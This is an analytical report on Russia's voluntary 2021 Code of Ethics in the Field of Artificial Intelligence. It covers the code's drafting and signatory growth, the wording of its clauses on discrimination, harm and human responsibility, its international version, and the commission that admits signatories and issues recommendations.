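# Russia's 2021 AI Ethics Code and the Commission That Implements It

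## Who wrote the code and who has joined it

The Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence is a Russian set of principles for the people and organisations that develop, supply, use or make rules for AI systems. It opened for signature in Moscow on 26 October 2021. Signing is voluntary, the text is not legally binding, and it applies only to civilian AI, according to the code's website, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*. The opening clauses of the Russian text, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, limit it to ethical questions that neither legislation nor technical regulation yet covers.

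The AI Alliance, an industry association, led the drafting of the code, and government bodies also took part. Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, chairs the commission that admits signatories, keeps their public register and issues recommendations. According to the website, the code had 1,294 signatories in April 2026.

### The AI Alliance

Herman Gref, chief executive of the state-controlled bank Sberbank (now known as Sber), announced the alliance on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, the bank's annual AI conference. TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO* lists the six members he named: Sberbank, the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group (renamed VK in 2021), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund. Gref said the alliance's partners in government were Maxim Akimov, a deputy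 prime minister, and the Ministry of Economic Development, which was to be responsible for AI.

At first the alliance was not a legal entity. EWDN reported that its members planned, two years before the code, to agree on common principles for using data and to take part in preparing new regulations, without asking for money from the state budget. In November 2020 the alliance's then head, Kirill Bulatov, said that the member companies funded it and that it took no state money, according to an item on the home page of AI Alliance Russia. However, the state controlled three of the six founders: Sberbank, the investment fund and, through its parent Gazprom, Gazprom Neft. Large industrial companies joined later. Skoltech, a Moscow technology university, lists the steelmaker Severstal, the petrochemical company Sibur and the property developer Samolet among the members.

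Sber has the most influence in the alliance. Sber's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, chairs the alliance's supervisory board, and many of the code's signing ceremonies have taken place at Sber's conference. The business daily Kommersant (2021) described the bank as the corporation "responsible" for developing AI in Russia. A government document on the national AI roadmap, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists measures by Sber and the investment fund alongside the state's federal AI project, with the Ministry of Economic Development as coordinator.

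This fits the argument of Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2021), in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, that state-owned firms lead Russia's AI policy, ahead of the government and the private sector. They also argued that official distrust of Yandex had pushed it out of national planning. The code is a partial exception, because Yandex was among the first to sign and one of its managers sits on the commission. People also move between the ministry and the alliance. Valeria Vorobyova, the alliance's director since March 2025, previously ran the ministry department that oversaw work on the national AI strategy.

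### Why a code came before a law

President Vladimir Putin approved that strategy in October 2019, a few weeks before Gref's announcement. It set out Russia's 2030 goals for AI in research, data, computing, training and regulation. Kommersant reported that both the strategy and the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", which implements it, provided for a code of ethics. In August 2020 the government added a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024, which favoured removing legal obstacles to the technology and encouraging self-regulation, including ethical codes. In December 2020, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, Putin called for an internal moral and ethical code for the field and wanted professionals and business to help shape it.

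The people involved started with a voluntary code because, they said, it could quickly fill gaps in existing law, and industry-specific documents could add stricter rules later where the risks were higher. Vyacheslav Nikolaev, the head of MTS, told the launch forum that companies should restrain themselves without waiting for binding regulation. Ruslan Ibragimov of HSE University, who took part in the drafting, expected the code's provisions to pass into technical standards and legislation, "as has always happened in the history of law". Companies therefore had good reason to take part early, since they were helping to write rules that might one day bind them. Russia's first federal law on AI followed in July 2026, almost five years after the code was signed.

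### Drafting and signing

Accounts of who wrote the code differ in emphasis. In its release on the signing, AI Alliance Russia presented the code as its own work, done with support from the Presidential Administration, the Ministry of Economic Development and the Analytical Center for the Government, a research body that serves the cabinet. TASS named the alliance, the Analytical Center and the ministry as joint authors. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, also described the three as drafting the code together, but its headline credited the Analytical Center with releasing it.

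In 2021 the drafters discussed the text at the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament), the Civic Chamber (a state-backed consultative body) and Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation. It is hard to tell how many people had a real say. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said about 500 experts took part in developing the code. The alliance's slide presentation, also titled *AI Ethics Code*, reports that the drafters discussed it with more than 1,000. The two numbers may refer to different groups, and neither comes with a list of names or a record of what the consultation changed.

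The signing took place at the TASS news agency in Moscow, during a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". Chernyshenko attended, as did Sergey Kiriyenko, the first deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Administration, and Tatyana Matveeva, who heads the president's department for information technology. Participants signed with Gosklyuch, a state service for electronic signatures on mobile phones, which debuted at the event.

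All six members of the alliance signed. So did the telecoms company Rostelecom, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the security-software firm InfoWatch, the property website Cian, the Skolkovo innovation foundation, and universities and research institutes including HSE University, Skoltech and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. HSE also listed the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre, and the Sirius educational centre as signatories. Neither is among the hundred names on an early copy of the register, AI Alliance Russia's *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ*, so they may have completed the formalities later or not at all.

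Most of these organisations had no written AI ethics policy before the code. According to Kommersant, only three companies in Russia had one: Sberbank, Yandex and the software developer ABBYY.

### From 30 signatories to 1,294

Eight more organisations joined at AI Journey on 10 November 2021, bringing the total to about 30. They included the face-recognition company VisionLabs and Bauman Moscow State Technical University. At the launch Chernyshenko had hoped that as many as 100 more would join by the end of that year, but this took considerably longer. About a year after the code's adoption the total was 113, according to AI Alliance Russia's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*. The twelve newcomers it lists were mostly big companies or their subsidiaries, such as Russian Railways, Sibur and the digital arm of the truck maker KAMAZ.

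In between, the organisers held signing ceremonies at technology conferences around the country. Twenty organisations signed at one, fourteen at another, eleven from the Far East at the Eastern Economic Forum, and ten from Siberia in Tomsk. The early register reflects this route, with names grouped by region, first Nizhny Novgorod, then the oil region of Yugra, then Udmurtia and Novosibirsk.

Technology companies make up most of that first hundred. The rest include two regional ministries of digital development (Kuzbass and Novosibirsk), the city administration of Nizhny Novgorod and a public-services centre in Yakutia. The list also includes the Siberian branch of the Russian Academy of Sciences, a polytechnic college, an orthopaedic research institute, a chemicals producer and a food-delivery service. Later rounds had a similar mix. AI Alliance Russia's *New entrants join the AI Code of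 Ethics at the Gravity 2024* (2024) lists seven organisations, including the Presidential Academy, which trains civil servants, and the government's Financial University.

By September 2023 more than 200 organisations had joined, from 27 Russian regions and 17 jurisdictions, according to AI Alliance Russia. By the summer of 2024 there were more than 400. Fewer than 100 of the organisations added in those months joined at ceremonies for which the alliance gives a number, so many of the others presumably applied without a public event.

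The largest jump came on 18 September 2024, when 423 organisations joined at the International Technology Congress, bringing the total to 820. According to AI Alliance Russia's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024), most of them joined through two associations: Russoft, which represents software companies, and the Association of Laboratories for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. Only ten organisations signed separately. Companies that join through an association become "associate signatories", a category first used that day. They declare their adherence to the code but have no role in the commission's work or in the system of ethics officers, the employees whom full signatories appoint to apply the code internally.

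About half of the 820 were therefore associates, so the growth from 400 to 820 does not mean that the number of organisations actively working with the code doubled.

The figures are slightly inconsistent. Subtracting 423 from 820 leaves 397, but the alliance had already announced more than 400 before the congress. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a legal-news item, gives the same 423 and 820, but its source was the National Center for AI Development, a government body, so it is not an independent check.

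Growth since then has followed the same pattern. The total was over 900 in June 2025 and 1,294 in the April 2026 copy of the website. Another 73 organisations joined on 17 September 2025, too few to explain the increase. Three associations are also listed at that event in the website's news list, and their member companies might account for the rest if the alliance counted them as it had counted Russoft's. The website's single total does not separate associates from full signatories.

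No later total seems to be public. Chernyshenko was still quoting the code in a lecture at the International Youth Festival in September 2026, but RT's report on the lecture, *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026), includes no new figure.

The total counts the organisations that have declared support for the code, directly or through an association. Rosatom and a provincial web studio each count as one signatory, so the total is a poor measure of how much of Russia's AI development the code covers. The early list of names is more informative. Sber, Yandex, VK and MTS were on it from the first day, so within weeks the code nominally covered much of the country's large-scale commercial AI work. The total also doesn't show whether a signatory has changed how it builds or uses AI.

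### Signatories abroad

The code was open to foreign organisations from the start, and officials saw a commercial benefit in this. Matveeva said at the signing that it would let Russian developers bring products to international markets with confidence. Valentin Makarov, the president of Russoft, argued similarly in 2024 that the Russian market is too small for companies that want to lead in AI, so they need partnerships with the BRICS countries and standards that match theirs.

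Most recruitment has happened at events Russia hosts for friendly or non-aligned countries. At the Russia–Africa forum in St Petersburg in July 2023, fifteen companies from twelve countries joined, according to AI Alliance Russia's *At the Russia-Africa forum, 15 foreign companies joined the Artificial Intelligence Code* (2023). Ten of the countries were African, including Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and South Africa, and the other two were Cyprus and Israel. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC wrongly reported that twelve African countries, including Kenya, had signed the code, when the signatories were companies and two of their home countries are not in Africa. Belarus came next, with four organisations joining at an AI forum there in October 2023 and six at a later forum held at an institute of the country's Academy of Sciences.

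In September 2024 the alliance counted 27 foreign participants from 20 countries. Eight more signed three weeks later, including organisations from Malaysia, India, Argentina and Serbia, but AI Alliance Russia's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum* (2024) still gives the figure as 27. The published foreign totals therefore evidently lag behind new signings.

The figures for 2025 are more consistent. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) put the foreign membership at more than 50 companies before the forum's June meeting in Nizhny Novgorod. At the meeting, 33 organisations from 22 countries joined, and AI Alliance Russia's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) put the new foreign total at over 80, roughly one in eleven of all signatories. The new signatories came mainly from Africa and Asia, with a few from Europe (Portugal,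 Serbia and the United Kingdom) and one Latin American country, Cuba.

On 28 February 2024, Neznamov signed a memorandum in Tehran with Behrouz Minaei, the head of Iran's state headquarters for developing AI and robotics. AI Alliance Russia's *Memorandum of Cooperation with Iran on AI ethics research signed in Tehran* (2024) and an Iranian government account, CISTC's *Iran, Russia launch cooperation in AI ethics*, both describe an agreement to cooperate on AI ethics. The memorandum did not make Iran a signatory of the code, but it is unusual for the commission of a voluntary industry code to sign an agreement with a foreign state agency.

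Some foreign signatories now meet with outside specialists in an International Expert Council on AI Ethics. The code's website lists 40 members from 23 countries, twelve of them African. Portugal is the only European Union country on the list, which includes no members from the United States or China. Most members run small technology firms or consultancies, or work at universities. Fadwa AlBawardi, who runs a Saudi consultancy, heads the council jointly with Sergey Kladko of Neimark University in Nizhny Novgorod. Neznamov is one of the other Russian members. The council's priorities include an international document on how different cultures interpret shared principles of AI ethics.

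## What the code asks of its signatories

The code is about ten pages long and has two sections. The first sets out principles in six groups, and the second covers who the code is for and how to join. Clause numbers here refer to the first section unless stated otherwise.

### Scope

The code's restriction to civilian AI is unusual. In *Ethical codes of AI development and use*, Olga Savvina (2025) of RUDN University in Moscow compared the code with the Asilomar principles from a 2017 conference in California, the European Commission's 2019 guidelines and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. She found that only the Russian code is limited to civilian AI. She thinks this limit seriously narrows the code's application, but she criticizes the other three documents more harshly for leaving out war, which she compares to fantasy.

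The code covers only civilian AI, but signatories can still make military AI. A company that makes targeting software can sign the code and apply it only to its civilian products. Systems with both civilian and military users are a problem because the preamble limits the code to systems used "exclusively" for civilian purposes. Read literally, that leaves out face-recognition software that a city and an army both use.

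The code does not cover matters the law already settles, so its scope shrinks whenever parliament legislates on AI, as it did for large foundation models in July 2026. Two clauses are slightly inconsistent with this limit because they restate duties that companies have whether or not they sign. Clause 1.3 requires AI actors to know and obey Russian law at every stage of their work, and clause 2.6 repeats this requirement for personal data.

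The code defines "AI actor" very broadly. Its second section lists developers, customers, data suppliers, manufacturers, operators, experts who evaluate systems, people who write AI regulations and standards, and anyone else whose actions could affect a system's results. Foreigners are included if the system operates in Russia or concerns people there. But only those who join have agreed to follow the code.

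The preamble allows more detailed documents for particular industries. AI Alliance Russia published one such document, a draft annex on education, in November 2025. It calls for a procedure to assess whether AI in teaching and research is useful, effective and ethically acceptable.

### Must, should and recommended

The provisions differ in strength, most clearly in their Russian verbs. In the Russian text from AI Alliance Russia, the firm provisions mostly use *должны* ("must"), the clause on human supervision uses *следует* ("should"), and many other provisions use *рекомендуется* ("it is recommended").

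| Group | Must | Should, or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People's interests and rights | Treat people and their rights as the highest value; protect human autonomy; obey the law; guard against intentional discrimination | Use tools that detect discrimination; assess and monitor risks |
| 2. Responsibility | Match precautions to risk; prevent foreseeable, morally unacceptable consequences; prevent harmful use; protect data and systems | Develop a method of risk assessment; tell users about AI; cooperate on "strong" AI |
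| 3. Human accountability | Keep moral choice and responsibility with people | Supervise systems; work out who is responsible at each stage |
| 4. Proper and beneficial use | Use systems for their stated purpose; encourage safe and ethical AI | None |
| 5. Development above competition | None | Compare systems fairly; maintain professional skills; share data and knowledge |
| 6. Transparency about AI | None | Give users reliable information; raise public awareness |

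Even the firm provisions have no legal force. By joining, AI actors voluntarily agree to follow the code's "recommendations", a term that covers the whole text. "Must" therefore marks what the drafters thought essential. Savvina expects people to break such codes more often than laws, because morality carries no sanctions.

The last two groups contain no firm duties, although the heading of group 6 calls for "maximum" transparency. Most of the provisions that would help an outsider judge a system are in the right-hand column. A company can meet most of the firm duties, or decide that it has met them, without showing anyone its work. Group 5 also includes measures that have more to do with building up an industry than with ethics. Clause 5.3 recommends hackathons, school olympiads and attracting Russian investors.

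The alliance's English translation of the 2021 text, *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, obscures some of these differences. It translates *должны* as "must" in some places and "should" in others, so obeying the law (1.3) looks like a stronger duty than guarding against discrimination (1.4), even though the Russian verb is the same. It also says that AI actors "should" monitor risks over the long term and use reliable information when comparing systems, while the Russian text only recommends both.

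### Discrimination and risk assessment

Under clause 1.4, AI actors must take measures to ensure that the algorithms and data they use to classify people do not lead to *intentional* discrimination. This is a low bar because AI systems can discriminate without anyone intending it. Ignatyev (2022), in *AI Ethics in Focus on Interdisciplinary Research and Development of National Approaches*, lists poor data and badly configured systems among the causes of bias. He also distinguishes individual fairness, which means treating everyone equally, from group fairness, which means results do not differ systematically between groups such as men and women. A system could fail the group test badly and still comply with the firm part of clause 1.4 if the discrimination was unintentional.

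The clause also recommends methods and software that detect and prevent discrimination based on race, nationality, sex, political views, religion, age, social and economic status, or information about private life. This recommendation does not repeat the word "intentional".

Under an exception in brackets, those rules cannot count as discrimination if an AI actor has explicitly declared that its system works differently for groups of users segmented by these characteristics. Some exception of this kind is probably necessary, since a medical app, for example, has good reason to treat a child differently from an adult. But this one applies to race and religion as much as to age, and the AI actor doesn't have to justify the different treatment. The clause also doesn't specify where the declaration has to appear or who has to be able to read it.

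Clause 1.5 recommends that AI actors assess the risks their systems pose to individuals, society and the state, including the effect on human rights. Its wording on outside assessment is even weaker. Assessment of critical applications by a neutral third party or an authorised official body "is welcomed" (*приветствуется*) "in special cases". It must not harm the system's performance or security, or expose the developer's intellectual property or trade secrets. A developer that did not want an outside assessment could nearly always cite one of these conditions to avoid it.

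### Harm, disclosure and "strong" AI

Clause 2.4 has the strongest language. AI actors must not allow the use of AI to harm people's life or health, property or the environment. Any use of a system "capable of purposefully causing harm", including designing and testing it, is inadmissible (*недопустимо*).

The scope of this ban is unclear. Someone could deliberately misuse many ordinary systems, so a literal reading of "capable" would rule out much of the industry's work. The drafters more likely meant systems built to do harm. Since the code excludes military systems, the ban would then apply mainly to things like software for fraud or sabotage. Accidents come under clause 2.3, which requires AI actors to prevent or limit reasonably foreseeable consequences that are morally unacceptable. They are supposed to consult the code itself to decide what is morally unacceptable, which is somewhat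 circular.

The code recommends, but does not require, that signatories tell people they are dealing with AI when the interaction touches on human rights or critical areas of their lives, and that they let users end the interaction (2.5). The commission has since taken a similar position. In the FAQ on the code's website, AI Alliance Russia says disclosure is desirable but should not be a universal requirement, because in many situations it would be unjustified or the use of AI is already obvious.

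Clause 2.9 is titled "Control of the recursive self-improvement" of AI systems. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves its own design, and each improved version is better at making the next one. The body of the clause does not discuss this. It recommends that AI actors cooperate in identifying and checking information about ways to create universal or "strong" AI, and in preventing the threats such systems may pose. It also says that the use of "strong" AI must be under state control.

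The code does not define "strong" AI, and its second section refers readers to Russian legislation and strategy documents for its terms. The clause does not name a state body or explain what control would involve. It covers only the *use* of the technology, so a company trying to build such a system would have no duty under this clause to ask the state first or even inform it, although the recommendation to cooperate would apply.

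### Human responsibility

Under clause 3.2, AI actors must not hand responsible moral choices to an AI system or delegate responsibility for the consequences of its decisions. A human must always answer for everything the system does. In this clause "human" includes legal entities, so a company can be responsible without naming any individual.

The difficult question is usually whether the developer, the data supplier or the customer who used the system is to blame. Clause 2.2 sets a general rule that responsibility must correspond to the harm and to each actor's role and real influence. The code recommends, but does not require, working out the responsibilities of specific participants.

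Clause 3.1 adds that AI actors should arrange human supervision suited to the system's purpose, for example by recording important human decisions and logging how the system runs. People should also be able to cancel or prevent socially and legally significant decisions by the system, "where reasonably applicable".

### The support-measures clause

The second section contains one possible material reason to join. Under clause 2.1, joining and following the code "may be taken into account" when support measures are provided, or in other dealings with an AI actor or between AI actors. In Russian policy, "support measures" usually means things like grants, subsidies and tax relief.

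The clause allows a ministry to prefer signatories when it awards funding, and a large company to prefer them when it chooses suppliers. It does not guarantee any benefit, name a support scheme, or specify how much weight a signature should carry. If ministries and large companies did prefer signatories, joining would still be voluntary, but staying out could become expensive. The clause refers to both joining and *following* the code. A funder can easily check the public register to see whether a company has joined, but checking whether it follows the code would require looking at what the company does.

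### An example: age in credit scoring

Suppose a bank has signed the code and uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications. Its published terms state that age affects the score. A 68-year-old applies, and the bank refuses her because of her score. The case is hypothetical, but Interfax's *Artificial intelligence becoming widespread at biggest Russian banks* (2025) reported the central bank's finding that the country's largest banks use AI heavily, including for credit scoring.

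The bank must obey the law (1.3), protect the applicant's data and use representative datasets from reliable sources (2.6). It must use the model only for its stated purpose (4.1), so it could not reuse a credit score to screen job applicants. It must also accept responsibility for the refusal and not blame the model (3.2).

Under clause 1.4, the bank must check that the model does not intentionally discriminate, but it can invoke the exception because it has declared that it uses age. Without that declaration, it could not. Whether the exception fits is less clear. It covers rules for different groups of "users", and one could argue that the user of a scoring model is the bank's loan officer, not the applicant. It also fits a published rule for a particular age group better than a model in which age is one input among hundreds. The code doesn't settle either point.

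Under the weaker provisions, the bank should keep records and let an employee overturn the refusal, where reasonably applicable (3.1). The code recommends that the bank assess and monitor the model's risks (1.5), look for unintended bias (1.4), tell the applicant that she is dealing with AI (2.5) and give reliable information about the model's limitations (6.1). If the model counts as a critical application, an outside assessment would be welcome in special cases.

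None of this gives the applicant a right to the loan or to an explanation. The code leaves those questions to the law. Under the consumer credit law, a bank may refuse a loan without giving reasons, according to a consumer guide on the Dimitrovgrad city website.

She would do better under a separate code that the central bank sent to financial institutions in July 2025. This code is also advisory, as the Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) explains, but much more specific. The full text recommends that an employee review an AI decision whenever a customer asks, and that customers be able to deal with a person instead. It also recommends that banks leave race, nationality, language, religion and membership of political parties or public associations out of AI decisions, even if they have declared that they use these factors. The list is not exhaustive and does not include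 age, which the code mentions elsewhere as a vulnerability that banks should take into account when they design and use AI. So even under the stricter code the bank could probably keep age in its model, but it should consider how this affects older customers.

### The international version

AI Alliance Russia also has a later English version of the code for foreign signatories. The alliance removed the references to Russia from this version and left most of the rest unchanged.

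| Subject | Domestic version | International version |
|---|---|---|
| Law that AI actors must obey (1.3, 2.6) | Russian legislation | "National legislation" |
| Major decisions about AI (2.1) and encouraging its development (4.2) | Take account of "national priorities" | No mention of national priorities |
| Cooperation between developers (5.3) | A "national school" of AI development, with national tools and frameworks | An international school, with international frameworks |
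| Sources of investment (5.3) | Russian private investors and funds | Private investors and funds |
| Legal basis (second section, 1.1) | Russian legislation, including the constitution; the AI strategy, the National Security Strategy and the 2020 regulation concept; ratified treaties | The AI actors' national legislation and international treaties |
| Who counts as an AI actor (second section, 1.3) | People involved with systems that operate in Russia or concern people there | Anyone involved in a system's life cycle |

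The changes matter most for a foreign company. A Kenyan developer that signed the domestic version would agree to know and obey Russian law in all its work. If it signed the international version, it would agree to obey "national legislation", presumably Kenya's. Savvina described the code as oriented more towards universal values than national priorities. That fits the international version better, since the domestic one mentions national priorities twice.

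The international version also changes some wording. It only encourages long-term monitoring and fair comparisons, which is closer to the Russian than the earlier translation was. Its wording on harmful systems is stricter, changing from "unacceptable" to "prohibited", but the code is no more binding than before.

Both versions contain the same six groups of principles, the civilian limit, the rule on human responsibility, the word "intentional" in clause 1.4 and the exception for declared segmentation. Clause 2.9 still puts the use of what the new text calls "general" AI under the control of "the state", but no longer makes clear which state. The support-measures clause is similarly unclear, and a company in Nairobi could not tell from it whether any support would come from Moscow, its own government or a business partner.

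## What the commission does and how it is run

The code leaves many of its terms open, and the commission interprets them. It is also supposed to monitor how well signatories follow the code. The commission's regulation, dated May 2022 and available from AI Alliance Russia, describes it as the collective body of a voluntary association of companies, research institutions and public organisations. The regulation gives it no power to fine anyone or to stop a product.

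| Body | Who belongs to it | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics officers | One person from each full signatory | Apply the code in their own organisations; approve the commission's regulation; elect its members and chair |
| Commission | At least seven representatives of signatories, plus observers without a vote | Admits signatories; issues recommendations; monitors how the code works in practice |
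| Secretariat | The AI Alliance | Organises meetings and votes; keeps the minutes and the register |
| Supervisory council | Not specified in the commission's regulation | Coordinates state bodies, business, experts and religious representatives; receives the commission's proposals and annual report |

### Elections and members

Candidates for the commission nominate themselves, and the ethics officers vote on them. Only representatives of signatories can be members, and the regulation calls for a balance between companies on one side and research and public organisations on the other. Terms last two years, with no limit on re-election. The regulation does not weight votes by the size of the organisation, so Sber's ethics officer apparently has the same voting power as a small web studio's.

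A person can also join the commission without being elected. The head of a working group automatically becomes a member, and the commission can create working groups itself.

The chair has considerable power. A decision needs a simple majority and then the chair's approval. The regulation does not cover what happens if the chair withholds approval. The chair also sets the agenda and chooses which questions go to a vote by correspondence.

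In July 2024 the ethics officers re-elected Neznamov as chair, according to AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024). The announcement gives no vote totals and mentions no other candidate. The next election was due in July 2026, but no report of one seems to be public. The code's website still listed Neznamov as chair in a copy from April 2026, before his term ended. He may have won another term since, or the commission may have carried on without a vote.

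That copy of the website lists 23 people. Nine work for companies, including Yandex, MTS and the mobile operator VimpelCom, and six work at universities. Most of the others represent associations and foundations, such as Russoft, the Skolkovo Foundation and the AI Alliance itself. Sergey Astakhov of the government's Analytical Center joined as an observer. Nobody on the list comes from a consumer, patients' or human-rights organisation, although the code is mainly about protecting people from harm caused by AI systems.

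The working groups write most of the detailed guidance. The regulation requires three, on risk assessment, best practices and the code's effectiveness. The commission later added groups on medicine, education and justice. Global Digital Forum counted these six in June 2025, and the website now lists a seventh, on journalism.

### Andrey Neznamov's case for soft rules

Neznamov has a PhD in law and heads Sberbank's Center for Human-Centric AI. The AI Alliance formally runs the secretariat, but the commission's executive secretary, Sofia Fokina, also works at his centre.

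Neznamov set out his views on regulation with two Sberbank colleagues in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025). They argue that many countries are wary of a single law for all AI and prefer rules they can adapt, and they describe Russia's approach as a "hybrid" of legislation, ethics and technical standards. The article credits the code to the alliance and its supporters in government and universities, but does not mention what Neznamov did in the drafting.

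The article approves of binding rules for particular uses of AI, such as the requirement to register medical software as a medical device. It also describes 16 regulatory sandboxes, mostly in transport and health, where companies can test new technology under temporary exemptions from ordinary rules. Since 2024, these companies have had to insure themselves against harm to people's life, health or property. When someone is hurt, a commission looks into the circumstances. Neznamov and his colleagues see the code as adding to laws like these and covering matters where legislators have not yet decided what to require.

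Their evidence for this approach is fairly thin. In two surveys they cite, the share of Russian AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. That suggests the rules did not bother most developers, but it does not show whether the rules protected anyone. At the July 2024 meeting, speakers also claimed that soft regulation lets Russia's AI industry develop faster than those of countries with strict rules. The AI Alliance announcement includes no figures to support this, and even if it did, differences in investment and access to chips would make the comparison difficult.

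### Admission, monitoring and removal

An organisation joins the code by sending in an application, which the commission approves. It sometimes approves large batches, such as 39 applications at once in September 2023. Applicants do not have to show that they already follow the code. If the commission has doubts, it can discuss the applicant further or refer the case to the supervisory council or the ethics officers. After approval, the secretariat has one working day to publish the names of the organisation and its ethics officer, so outsiders know whom to contact.

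The ethics officer is supposed to introduce the code within the organisation and pass on the commission's decisions. The regulation gives officers no authority to delay a product and no protection if they disagree with their employer, so how much they can do depends on the employer.

The commission can ask signatories for information, but a signatory's officer has to provide it only if doing so does not breach confidentiality requirements. If an officer repeatedly fails to provide information without good reason, the secretariat may ask the organisation to appoint someone else. This remedy is odd, because the employer may well have made the decision to withhold the information.

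The regulation lists four grounds for removing an organisation from the register:

- the organisation asks to leave;
- it closes or reorganises, except where it only changes its legal form;
- it violates the code;
- the commission confirms that it does not meet the code's requirements.

The regulation does not specify how the last two grounds differ, who investigates a violation, whether the organisation can respond, or how it could appeal. For violations, the commission prepares a proposal for the supervisory council, which presumably makes the final decision. There are no lesser penalties, such as a formal warning.

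There is no sign that the commission has ever used this procedure. The news list on the code's website goes back to 2021 and includes no expulsion, no finding against a signatory and no annual report. The commission is supposed to report every year on how signatories apply the code, but the regulation requires it to submit the report only to the supervisory council, so the reports may exist without being public.

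In July 2024 Neznamov summed up the commission's first two years, listing more than 20 rounds of signing, two industry declarations, the working groups' recommendations and a forthcoming book. The published summary does not mention an assessment of any signatory. Praise has been more visible than criticism, with awards for AI ethics given at the AI Ethics Forum in 2023 and 2024.

Members of the public can use a form on the website to ask the commission a question or report an unethical use of AI, and AI Alliance Russia promises them a reply. But the regulation has no procedure for deciding complaints, so someone who reports a company may not get a ruling.

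### State bodies and the Bank of Russia

Under clause 1.4 of the regulation, the commission does not consider how the code applies to the work of executive, legislative or judicial bodies, oversight agencies or the Bank of Russia. Its remit therefore excludes some of the most consequential uses of AI, including those in policing, the courts and decisions about benefits.

The exclusion also makes some signatures less meaningful. The regional digital ministries of Kuzbass and Novosibirsk have signed the code, but the commission cannot examine whether they follow it. The exclusion does not cover private suppliers or state-owned companies such as Sber. If a face-recognition company has signed, the commission could ask the company about its software but could not consider how the police use it.

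The commission still gives general advice on these subjects. Its working group on justice includes a judge from a city court in the Amur region, and its 2024 book has entries on mass video surveillance, crime prediction and judges' use of AI. In finance, Russia's central bank has its own code of recommendations, which by the bank's own assessment the market already follows.

### Recommendations and the White Paper

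The commission released its first recommendations, on self-driving cars, in the summer of 2023. Guidelines on recommender systems followed in September, seven weeks after a federal law requiring websites to disclose their use of such systems. According to AI Alliance's *The Commission for the Implementation of the Code of Ethics* (2023), the group that wrote the guidelines had two leaders, one from MTS and the other from the Internet Video Association.

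In 2024 the commission published recommendations on algorithmic transparency and on digital imitations of people. It then collected much of this work in a book, AI Alliance's *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024). Neznamov was the editor-in-chief and Alexander Krainov of Yandex was the scientific editor. More than 90 experts contributed, according to Global Digital Forum. The book covers 42 questions, from job losses and biased algorithms to whether people should form emotional attachments to AI. Its editors present it as a starting point for discussion and don't claim to have universal answers.

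**Self-driving cars.** The book's first question is what a self-driving car should do if it cannot avoid a collision. This is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one. According to the book, all lives are equally valuable, so programmers never need to decide whose life matters more and should make the car obey traffic rules and cause the least harm.

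This does not quite solve the problem. If a car has to hit either one person or three, causing the least harm means comparing the two outcomes, but another recommendation rules out building any ethical assessment of harm into the system. That recommendation may be meant only to say that a car should not, for example, prefer a young person to an old one, but its wording is much broader. The text mentions a French ethics committee's proposal that the car choose at random, which would avoid the comparison, but does not adopt it.

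The practical advice is better. Developers should set limits on speed, visibility and tyre grip for different conditions, so that the car rarely gets into such a situation. The car may break a traffic rule if absolutely necessary to avoid a collision. An engineer could use these recommendations, whereas the code itself only tells developers to prevent harm.

A digital imitation uses AI to reproduce a person's appearance, voice or behaviour. The April 2024 recommendations cover imitations of living, dead and non-existent people, and AI Alliance Russia describes them as a guide for developers, researchers and users. According to the White Paper's summary, the commission considers such imitations acceptable under certain conditions. A living person must give explicit consent and understand the purpose, the audience and the conditions of use. A dead person's relatives should consent. The imitation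 should carry a clear label for as long as it is on screen, and developers of AI companions should warn users about the risk of attachment.

These conditions are much more specific than anything in the code, which does not mention imitations. But the White Paper does not explain which relatives have to agree, or what happens if they disagree. It allows relatives and friends to make an imitation for their own private use without the dead person's consent, though it says this needs serious discussion with a psychologist. It quotes one psychologist who warns that talking to an imitation can prevent people from grieving.

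The White Paper also contains a rare account of a commission vote. Members discussed the psychological risks and decided "by a majority of votes (43%)" to bring in specialists. But the regulation requires more than half of the votes, so this may have been an informal poll with several options.

**Transparency.** The White Paper's entry on the "black box" problem, the difficulty of finding out why an AI system produced a result, is the weakest of the three. It claims that people can understand and explain only primitive AI systems, which do not work well, but then describes methods for explaining more complex ones, such as a medical system that lists the factors behind a treatment recommendation.

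It recommends that developers disclose what they trained a system to do, how they measured its performance, which algorithms they used and where the system is suitable for use. This can help. In one of the book's examples, radiologists wasted time rechecking a cancer-detection system's false alarms because the developers had not told them they had made it very sensitive. But such disclosure describes the system as a whole, so the 68-year-old loan applicant in the earlier example might learn how the bank tested its model but not why it refused her. The book advises users like her to read the licence agreement, ask the developer questions and take courses on AI.

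### Must people always know that they are dealing with AI?

The commission's short answer, also given in the FAQ on the code's website, is no. The longer answer in the AI Alliance book shows how the commission interprets the code. The White Paper keeps the threshold in clause 2.5 (human rights or critical areas of people's lives) and adds guidance on what does and doesn't meet it.

It goes further than the code on honesty. Developers should not tell users that an AI is a real person. Users should be able to ask whether they are dealing with AI and get a truthful answer, even where the developer did not need to disclose this unprompted.

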